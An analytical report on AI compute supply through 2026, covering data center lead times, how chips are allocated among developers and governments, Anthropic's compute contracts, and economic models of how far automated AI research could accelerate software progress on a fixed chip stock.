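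Growth in the size of single sites may still slow. In June, Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* forecast that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when the completion of sites at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and Hyperion would return growth to the earlier trend. Hyperion has since slipped to the end of 2028, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* show that the forecast for Cedar Rapids has been cut from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million. A site on the seven-month trend would have about 4.5 million by November 2027. Developers can spread their chips over more sites, so total compute could keep growing at its current pace for longer.

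### From decision to use

Suppose a developer has the equivalent of 1 million H100s, about as much as Abilene holds, and decides in December 2026 that it needs more chips than it has already ordered. It can order the chips, prepare the site and arrange power at the same time, so the total wait is about as long as the slowest of the three. The waits below assume that the developer already has land and can get turbines.

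| What the developer does | Wait | Earliest use |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over a data center that is already running | About 1 month | January 2027 |
| Orders chips for a building with spare power | More than 12 months | Early 2028 |
| Builds a new site of about 400 MW | About 16 months | April 2028 |
| Builds a new site of 800–1,000 MW | 25–32 months | January to August 2029 |
| Builds several gigawatts | 3–5 years | Late 2029 to 2031 |

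In a recent example of the one-month route, Anthropic announced on May 6, 2026 that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, and Epoch assumes that it started by June 1. That would add about 276,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of the example developer's stock. This route only works if another company is willing to give up its chips.

To double its compute, the developer needs another million H100-equivalents. These would need about 800 MW with chips like Abilene's, or about 400 MW with the more efficient chips that Epoch expects at Hyperion. The site would therefore likely be ready between April 2028 and the middle of 2029. A builder as fast as xAI could have a site of either size ready by about April 2028. Building even faster would gain little, because the chips themselves take more than a year.

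A tenfold increase takes 9 million more. Even with Hyperion's expected chips, that means about 3.5 GW of IT power and roughly $135 billion, more than any single site in Epoch's November ranking of planned data centers. Stargate is an example of building at several sites at once. Work on six of its sites began between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and five of them are due to finish at the end of 2028, about three years later. Hyperion's schedule suggests four to five years if the developer depends on new utility plants. The delay is similar in the scenario in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, where most of the capacity from a European decision in 2026 arrives in 2030 or 2031.

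The new chips will also add proportionally less to the developer's stock by the time they arrive. If its existing orders keep that stock growing at the world's slower pace of a doubling every ten months, it will already have about 3 million H100-equivalents in April 2028, and the extra million would increase that by a third. To double its planned stock by then, it would have to order 3 million extra now instead of 1 million, from suppliers that have no spare capacity.

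## Who gets the chips when there are not enough?

Suppliers divide scarce chips by contract, by price and by their own choice of customers, and governments forbid some sales. A developer that pulled ahead through automated research could probably buy compute from weaker competitors within months. It would have much more trouble getting compute from its strongest American rivals, which own their chips or hold contracts about as large as its own. Chinese rivals have far less compute, largely because of American export controls.

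### How suppliers divide scarce capacity

Allocation is the way a supplier divides scarce wafers, memory, packaging or chips among its customers. Buyers can best secure a share by signing early. In a long-term contract, the buyer often promises to pay for a minimum amount even if it uses less. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic has committed to pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft under such contracts. Payment is due only as the cloud companies deliver the capacity, so the contracts give Anthropic a place in the queue but don't ensure that the data centers will be ready on time.

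Some buyers also pay in advance, which helps the supplier finance new capacity. In autumn 2021, during a general chip shortage, Nvidia signed supply agreements worth $3.43 billion and paid $1.64 billion of that up front. Demand for its gaming chips fell the next year, and Nvidia took a charge of about $1.3 billion, largely for inventory it could no longer sell as planned.

In a shortage, most suppliers raise prices somewhat and ration what they have instead of selling only to the highest bidders, because they will still need their other customers afterward.

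Once chips are running, their owner decides who uses them, subject to its contracts. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists four of those five companies among the main ones they rent from.

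### What decided earlier shortages

When the pandemic closed their plants in spring 2020, carmakers cut their chip orders, and makers of laptops and game consoles took the capacity. Car sales recovered in the autumn, but by then the foundries were full. The consulting firm AlixPartners estimated in September 2021 that the shortage would reduce that year's vehicle production by 7.7 million and the industry's revenue by $210 billion.

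The missing parts often cost only a few dollars each, so a carmaker would gladly have paid many times the usual price to finish a car, but that was not enough to get chips quickly. Car chips brought in only about 3% of TSMC's revenue in 2020, and the foundry had commitments to its other customers. In early 2021, American, German and Japanese officials asked Taiwan for help. TSMC raised its output of the car industry's control chips by about 60% that year, yet shortages continued into 2022. Toyota held out longer than most because it had told its suppliers to keep two to six months of chips in stock, but it still had to cut its planned output for September 2021 by 40%. General Motors later arranged for the foundry GlobalFoundries to set aside capacity for GM's suppliers.

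Apple usually got access to TSMC's newest processes first. Press reports in 2023 put its share of the first 3-nanometer output at about 90%. Apple orders large numbers of phone chips on a yearly schedule and commits to new processes earlier than most other customers. Its phone chips are also small, which suits a new process because each defect spoils less of the wafer. TSMC's largest customer, which analysts take to be Apple, brought in about a quarter of the foundry's revenue in 2023. Nvidia's share was less than half as large, but it grew quickly with AI, and in early 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Nvidia had become TSMC's largest customer. Nvidia needed years to reach that position, even with the strongest demand in the industry.

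In 2023 and 2024, the shortage was in packaging. TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, said in September 2023 that the company could meet only about 80% of demand and that the shortage would last about a year and a half. Nvidia had to choose which customers to supply. One that did well was CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency miner that rents out AI chips. Nvidia invested $100 million in it in April 2023, and that August CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion with its Nvidia chips as collateral. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all designing chips to replace Nvidia's, so Nvidia had good reason to want other large buyers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in February 2024 that the company tried to "allocate fairly" and avoided sending chips to customers whose data centers were not ready. Even very rich buyers could not get all the chips they wanted by offering more money. Oracle's chairman, Larry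 Ellison, later described a dinner at which he and Elon Musk had begged Huang for chips: "Please take our money."

Memory went to the buyers who signed first. In October 2025, the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix said it had already sold its entire 2026 output. By December, its American competitor Micron had agreed prices and volumes for all the high-bandwidth memory it would make in 2026. Micron also closed its consumer memory business to concentrate on larger customers. OpenAI signed letters of intent with SK Hynix and Samsung in October 2025 for up to 900,000 wafers of memory a month, which analysts put at around 40% of world output. These letters are much weaker than orders, but they show how far ahead developers were planning. According to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026), the market researcher IDC now estimates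 that supply agreements and AI orders take about half of all memory capacity. IDC expects shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14% in 2026.

### Anthropic and Colossus 1

Anthropic ran short of compute in early 2026, and customers ran into usage limits. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, when the company had planned for tenfold. OpenAI had signed for more capacity, and Kim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that it was already presenting this to investors as an advantage.

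Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, had bought xAI and had a large data center, Colossus 1, to spare. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that signal delays and mismatched chips caused trouble when SpaceX tried to link Colossus 1 to its other sites. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* adds that the mixture of chip types made the site poorly suited to training xAI's model, Grok. A large training run needs thousands of chips to work in step, so the slowest ones hold back the rest. Answering customers' requests is easier to split up, and Anthropic uses the site for that.

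*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms in the two companies' filings. As of June, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for about 325,000 Nvidia chips at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, or roughly $3,800 per chip per month. After the first three months, either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice. Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term, and SpaceX told regulators it could easily find other customers for the chips.

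By October, Anthropic and SpaceX had enlarged their deal to as much as $120.5 billion. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which should happen in December. Neither company can give notice before January 2027 under one agreement or March 2027 under the other.

SpaceX quickly became one of Anthropic's main suppliers. Bloomberg identified Anthropic as the customer that paid SpaceX about $5 billion in the third quarter. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure in that quarter at nearly $10 billion. On these figures, about half of that spending went to SpaceX, which Anthropic had not used as a supplier in April.

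Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 is the best evidence that a developer with enough revenue can outbid a rival. But xAI was a weak rival, which Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes as unable to make use of Colossus 1, and the buildings were already running. Musk said in November that Anthropic was asking SpaceX for a further 10 GW (Seyfferth, *Musk*, 2026). That is about ten times the IT power of Colossus 2 in mid-2026, so SpaceX would have to build most of it first.

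### What the leading developers hold and have ordered

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute that five American developers were using for research, training and customers at the end of 2025. The ranges in this table are Epoch's 90% confidence intervals. The contracts are those counted by mid-November 2026 in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026).

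| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Range | Signed compute contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | $730 billion |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Uses Google's own chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | $672 billion |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | $65 billion (all of Meta), besides Meta's own chips |
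| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Uses SpaceX's own chips |

Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch bases its figures mostly on their power capacity and spending. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least certain because both parent companies also use their chips for other purposes.

OpenAI had about one and a half times as much compute as Anthropic. The world's compute doubles every seven months, so that gap equals about four months of growth at the world's pace. The gap has probably shrunk since. You finds that Anthropic's compute spending is quadrupling each year while OpenAI's is tripling. If OpenAI keeps to its 2026 budget of about $50 billion, Anthropic's spending in the third quarter was about four-fifths of OpenAI's quarterly average for the year.

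Contracts have grown even faster than spending. In December 2025, Anthropic told investors that it would spend $180 billion on rented servers by 2029. By September 2026, its announced deals were worth up to $517 billion and covered at least 14.8 GW, according to a count by The Information, a technology news site, cited in 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛*. OpenAI predicted in a document for investors that Anthropic would have only 7–8 GW before the end of 2027, according to Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, now puts Anthropic at 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and more than 15 GW in 2028. OpenAI is planning for 30 GW by 2030.

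Much of the contracted capacity does not exist yet. Anthropic has signed for 15 GW, but only 5.9–9.6 GW of that is at specific sites, according to Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026). If the rest needs new buildings, most of it can't arrive before spring 2028, even if work starts now.

The contracts also make it hard for a developer to give up compute. AIStockWire marks $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, although Anthropic can end the largest ones if the supplier commits a serious breach. OpenAI has not disclosed most of its cancellation terms. If either company fell behind in software and lost customers, it would still hold the chips it had promised to pay for and could use them for research, at least until it ran out of money.

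### Governments as allocators

The United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022, and a year later it extended the rules to chips that Nvidia had redesigned to stay just under the first limits. It has since both tightened and loosened its restrictions. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful version of the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the U.S. government received 25% of the revenue.

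Chinese developers could also rent Nvidia chips in data centers outside China, which involved no export to China. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for advanced AI chips in any data center that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

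The alternative is Chinese chips, chiefly from Huawei. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) compares Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, with Colossus 2, and finds that Horinger has about 7% as much compute. China has abundant energy, so the limit is the chips. Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia, and its best ones do less calculation for the same power. Comparing two sites can't establish the gap between two countries, since China may spread its chips more widely, but low chip output affects every site.

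Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses foreign Nvidia chips entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A company that wants looser rules has reason to describe the damage as large. Other evidence suggests Chinese chips can take over part of the work. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, says Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial customer traffic for one of its models. That would free some of its Nvidia chips for training.

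Money would not solve Chinese developers' chip shortage, and they also have less of it than their American rivals. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. An American leader's advantage over Chinese developers therefore rests on hardware as well as software, and the hardware advantage changes slowly. Chips are divided much more evenly among American developers.

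### Could a leader outbid everyone?

There is a good economic argument that the leader could outbid others for chips. If its software gets four times as much useful work from each chip, each chip can earn the leader more than it earns anyone else, so the leader can afford to pay more. There are also many chips to bid for. Google's roughly 5 million H100-equivalents make up about a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which implies a world total of about 20 million. The five developers in the table used about 6 million. Most of the rest serves other companies' products and cloud customers, and some of those customers would be outbid when their contracts ended.

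The strongest rivals could get more chips without outbidding anyone. Google owns about three times as much compute as Google DeepMind uses. If Google thought it was losing the AI race, it could shift chips to its researchers from advertising, search or cloud customers, whatever other companies bid. Meta could do the same on a smaller scale.

Google competes with Anthropic and is also one of its main suppliers. Amazon and Google provide 11 GW of the 14.8 GW in The Information's count. In the filing for its stock offering, Anthropic warns investors that its cloud suppliers are also competitors and could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The contracts limit how far suppliers could do this, and Google would lose a very large customer if it broke one. The contracts give Anthropic less protection for capacity it has not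 yet ordered. SpaceX, a smaller rival, could take back the chips it provides to Anthropic by the end of May 2027 if it gave notice as soon as the agreements allowed.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also invested in Anthropic, so they profit when it does well. In April 2026, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on up to 5 GW of capacity from Amazon, which agreed to invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later (Axios, *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership*, 2026). An investor in the leading lab has a reason to serve it first. But the cloud companies supply more than one lab. AIStockWire counts $248 billion of Amazon contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic together, and Microsoft supplies both. A cloud company that helped one customer beat all the others would soon depend on that customer for most of its sales.

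SpaceX already has this problem, since Anthropic accounted for about a third of its third-quarter revenue. It also rents compute to Google and to the American startup Reflection AI, which agreed to pay $150 million a month through 2029, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026). Nvidia has invested in Reflection and makes the chips Reflection is renting, so it has an interest in keeping the startup in business, as it did with CoreWeave in 2023.

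Anthropic is trying to depend less on its competitors. Forlini describes a program called Anthropic Direct, under which the company arranges its own chips while partners provide the buildings and power. Anthropic needs outside financing to do this. The company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Lenders have been willing to provide the money so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's first large project, about $35 billion of which pays for Google's AI chips. Broadcom, which helps Google make those chips, has promised to support much of that financing if Anthropic stops paying.

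However, money has not enabled AI companies to get data centers quickly. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were both looking for data centers of only 20–30 MW because their gigawatt projects were late (Uko 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*). Each site would add perhaps 1% or 2% to either company's operating capacity.

A leader would therefore probably take compute from weak developers and small cloud customers first, leaving the few strongest competitors with a larger share of the world's chips. The leader's advantage over weak developers would grow, but it would gain much less on a rival such as Google or OpenAI.

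### Taking compute from customers

The leader's quickest reserve is the compute that serves its own customers, which it could give to automated researchers within days.

Anthropic has a fairly small reserve of compute that it could move from customers to research. Less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). If it had stopped serving all of them, it would have increased its research compute by roughly half. It would also have given up its $16.3 billion in revenue (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026), which was more than five dollars for each dollar it spent on compute to serve customers.

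By September, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, or about $5.4 billion a month. Moving half of its customer compute to research would increase its research compute by about a quarter and, if revenue fell in proportion, cost about $2.7 billion a month. The cost would be lower at first, because the company could take chips first from the customers who pay least per chip. It would rise later if the remaining customers looked for a more reliable supplier.

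Anthropic needs that revenue to keep the chips it has. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, most of them for compute, fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. That is about $5.9 billion a month, slightly more than the company was earning in September. Anthropic could take much of its compute away from customers only if its revenue kept growing fast or investors paid the difference.

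A rival may be able to move more chips from customers to research than the leader can. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two, so moving half of the customers' share would have increased its research compute by half. At July's revenue rate of a little over $40 billion a year, this would cost up to about $1.7 billion a month, though the loss could be smaller because many of OpenAI's roughly one billion users pay nothing. Moving every chip would double OpenAI's research compute but leave it with almost no income. If the leader's software had become four times as efficient, this would make up only one of the two doublings.

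Customers notice much smaller cuts. Second Thoughts reports that Anthropic accidentally made its coding tool worse at least three times while trying to free up computing capacity, and that one of the faults lasted more than a month. That spring, many expert users went back to OpenAI's tools, though OpenAI had also released a better model. In a general shortage, customers have fewer places to go, because a competitor needs spare chips to take them on. A leader that expected a short race might accept losing customers. It would have more reason to keep them if it expected the race to last years, because their spending would help its rivals order more chips.

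## How far can software progress go on a fixed stock of compute?

One widely cited model covers the case where AI systems do all of a developer's research on a fixed stock of chips. With middle values for its inputs, many of which are guesses, the model produces about four years of normal progress in the first year and only a little more than one in the second. Progress did speed up in 2026, but the leading developers were adding chips throughout, so nobody can yet tell how much of the speed-up would remain without new ones.

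The calculations below assume that automated researchers always have enough chips to test their ideas. If they didn't, progress would be slower than calculated.

### How research can feed on itself

The standard model comes from the economics of innovation. Call the level of a developer's software A, and say that A doubles when the same chips can do twice as much useful work, for example by running twice as many copies of an equally good model. Research effort, E, makes A grow. Past progress slows that growth, because researchers find the easy improvements first. In symbols:

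growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

The constant c sets the starting pace. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. When λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and when it is lower, they partly repeat each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how fast ideas get harder to find. When β is 1, the same team makes progress half as fast each time the software doubles.

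With human researchers, E grows only as fast as a company can hire. Automated researchers run on the developer's own chips, so software that does twice as much per chip lets the developer run twice as many of them. E then grows in step with A, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Better software now adds researchers but also leaves them with harder problems. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems, and progress speeds up. Progress keeps a steady pace if r is exactly 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

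Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 1, β is simply 1/r. An r of 1.5 therefore gives 2^(−1/3), so every doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the last. An r of 0.7 gives about 1.35 times. If the first doubling takes four months, the next ones take:

| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 months | 4 months | 4.0 months |
| Second | 5.4 | 4 | 3.2 |
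| Third | 7.2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Fourth | 9.8 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Fifth | 13.1 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Sixth | 17.7 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Total for a 64-fold gain | 57 months | 24 months | 15 months |

Software still improves a great deal when r is below 1, but it takes longer. The value of r also doesn't determine how fast research goes when AI first takes it over, so a developer could get a large one-time jump in speed and then slow down.

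At r = 1.5 the doublings shorten so quickly that the equation reaches infinite efficiency after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues note that real software has limits, so r must eventually fall below 1. The equation also treats two kinds of gain alike, which they call "potentially questionable". Software that runs twice as many researchers clearly doubles E, but it is much less clear how many extra researchers a cleverer AI model is worth.

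### Estimates of r

If research effort and software both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) estimates how quickly AI software has become more efficient. The compute needed to train an image recognition system to a fixed standard halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For language models, it halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The price of running a language model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months, though cheaper chips and thinner profit margins explain some of that. Eth and Davidson settled on a halving time of six months for both training and running models. They measured effort by the number of human researchers and concluded that software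 had probably improved faster than effort had grown, so r is probably above 1.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% credible intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only one lies wholly above 1. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a subfield, which misses useful work from neighboring fields. They conclude that the whole debate rests on data and assumptions "shakier than most people realize" and that experiments are now the best way to get better evidence.

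Chan and colleagues averaged the three subfields and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace for training efficiency, progress becomes ten times faster than today after about a year and a half.

Those estimates come from a period when compute was growing very quickly. Some improvements, like the transformer (the design behind today's language models), help a lot with large amounts of compute but little with small amounts. If growing compute made such discoveries possible, the estimates attribute too much of the progress to researchers, and r on a fixed stock would be lower. But the true r could be higher because most estimates leave out gains made after the main stage of training, such as better use of tools.

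Davidson and Houlden tried to correct for these problems in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They started from Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision and adjusted it step by step:

| Adjustment | r afterward |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
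| Gains made after the main stage of training | 4 |
| Chips for experiments stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines to find new methods for | 1.7 |
| Ideas get harder to find between now and 2030 | 1.2 |

Each of these corrections is larger than the gap between the final estimate and 1, so Davidson and Houlden use a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6. They think there is about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first.

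The pace of acceleration also depends on λ, and estimates of λ disagree. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe if people duplicate each other's work. Davidson and Houlden assume 0.6. With that value and the same r of about 1.4, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, and research takes about three years to become ten times faster instead of a year and a half.

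### How much progress, and where it stops

Davidson and Houlden simulated a developer whose AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally good copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, while the developer's stock of chips stays the same. They found about a 60% chance that software alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years. A year of progress means a year at the recent rate from chips and software together. Their model also assumes that a fixed supply of chips for experiments slows research to some extent, so it is more conservative than the simple equation above.

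The 60% depends mostly on the size of the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden assume that software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They based this range partly on asking five AI researchers, whose direct answers implied about 10, and partly on a formula. In the formula, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress only 2.8 times as fast, because they duplicate work and need chips. Having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, for a total of about 15. Davidson and Houlden lowered this figure because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

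Davidson and Houlden also assume that software has supplied half of recent progress. To fit three years of total progress into one year without new chips, software has to improve six times as fast as before. Their assumed range for the initial jump in speed gives about a 60% chance that it is larger than sixfold and a 17% chance that it is larger than twentyfold, which is the speed needed to fit in ten years of progress. These probabilities are almost the same as the model's final results, so the first-year results depend much more on the guess about the initial jump than on r. They say they do not put much faith in the specific numbers.

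How long the fast progress lasts depends on the compute ceiling, the furthest that software progress can go on a given compute stock. One estimate of the ceiling is based on comparing AI training with human learning. The assumption is that the first AI able to do all the research takes about 10^28 calculations to train. The brain does roughly 10^24 calculations in a lifetime of learning, so AI training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. The estimated range for this gain is a hundredfold to a millionfold.

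Human learning is probably far from the limit too. People see little data for the size of their brains, spend much of their time on things unrelated to their work, and share what they know only through language. Davidson and Houlden estimated each of these gaps and several others, and multiplied them to get another factor of 10^4 to 10^14. They cut the top of the range to 10^10 in case they had counted some gains twice. The ceiling is therefore a factor of 10^6 to 10^16 above the starting point. Effective compute, the amount of calculation multiplied by the efficiency of the software, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

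In the simulation, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the ceiling. A starting value of 1.2 drops below 1 about a sixth of the way there. With every input at its median, the equations give a little over four years of progress in the first year and slightly more than one in the second. After about two and a half years, software improves no faster than it did before automation, although it is only a little past halfway to the ceiling.

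The basic simulation also leaves out the months it takes to train new models. Davidson and Houlden ran a version in which the developer uses part of its efficiency gains to shorten training, and the results hardly changed.

New hardware adds little during such a year. If the world's compute grows about 2.3-fold a year once chipmakers have no more capacity to shift, the added hardware provides roughly four months of progress at the old pace, compared with four years from software. A gap between two developers' compute stocks matters about as little. A rival with half the leader's chips and equally good software would be less than four months behind at the old pace, provided the software works as well on the smaller stock.

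### The case for an early stop

Erdil and Barnett doubt that software-only acceleration would last for more than a tenfold gain in efficiency, according to Davidson and Houlden's summary of their argument. That gain would equal about a year of progress at the recent pace, while Davidson and Houlden estimate 6 to 16 years' worth. The main reason for doubt is that research needs chips as well as ideas. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes a post from Epoch AI, according to which the acceleration would last only until compute limited it, and nobody has a good estimate of when that would happen.

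One reason to expect software progress to stop early, even when experiments are plentiful, is that the largest measured gains are far smaller than a millionfold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That took a fast-growing research workforce. The comparison is imperfect because Davidson and Houlden's ceiling concerns how much better a model can get with the same compute, and matching an old model with less compute may run into limits sooner.

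AI may also improve some parts of the process much more than others. Suppose a training run spends half its time on calculation and half on moving data between chips. If automated researchers make the calculation ten times as fast, the whole run becomes only 1.8 times as fast, and no further improvement in calculation alone can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress is fast until the part AI hasn't improved takes up nearly all the time. Progress resumes only if AI learns to improve that part as well.

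Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them. On a fixed stock, progress would then stop once new algorithms needed more compute than the stock could provide. The available evidence shows that past improvements have worked best at large scale, but this may be because researchers knew compute would keep growing and so had good reason to look for methods suited to larger machines. If compute stopped growing, automated researchers would have just as good a reason to look for methods suited to the machines they had.

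### Is the loop strong enough already?

The models above start from full automation, which no developer has reached. Cunningham and colleagues asked instead whether the AI help researchers get today could sustain an acceleration with compute and staff held fixed. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

Past data suggest that one more point on the index takes about 15% more effective compute. Suppose a new model scores one point higher and makes research 15% more productive. If software improves in proportion to research, it gets about 15% better, which is enough to gain another point, and the cycle repeats. Each round would be larger than the last if a point raised research productivity by more than 15%, while a smaller gain would make the rounds shrink and the acceleration fade.

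Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain from two comparisons. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI's effect on engineers' productivity was still close to zero. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9% per point.

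The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overstate how much AI helps them. In a spring survey by METR (2026), technical workers' median estimate was that AI had raised the value of their work 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2–4% per point. A July note from METR (2026) starts from the eightfold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, a standard formula converts this to 2.8 times as much research output, or nearly 7% per point. The formula assumes that each new line of code is as good as an old one. The note gives the view of one METR researcher, Thomas Kwa, and others at METR disagree.

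The 15% threshold is uncertain too. It assumes that the efficiency of AI algorithms has tripled each year, matching the growth in research staff and compute. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold a year, which covers every stage of training. With that figure, returns to research are about twice as high and the threshold falls to about 7%, below their own estimate of the current gain. But OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than the calculation assumes, returns to research are lower and the threshold is above 15%.

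The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably risen since. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues similarly think that the gains have not yet reached the threshold, but that newer systems are likely getting close.

Compute grew about threefold a year in the data behind this calculation. A loop below the threshold can still speed up research, as AI tools already do, but the extra speed would gradually disappear if the stock of chips stayed fixed.

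Even a self-sustaining loop might not improve every AI ability, because it only requires AI to get better at AI research, where a program can check many of the results. Cunningham and colleagues think progress could be fast in coding and mathematics while more open-ended abilities improve slowly, at least for a time.

### The speed-up measured in 2026

METR estimated that Anthropic improved its models 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Mowshowitz, leaving out recent unreleased models would have lowered the estimate to about 1.7. Many experts had expected a smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had forecast 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

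In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR calls it plausible that Anthropic's models from July had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research.

Tadepalli gives AI less credit for the speed-up than METR does because Anthropic's compute was growing throughout. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress depends on research labor to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45. If AI doubled the effective labor and the chips stayed the same, progress would be only about 1.5 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require doubling the chips too.

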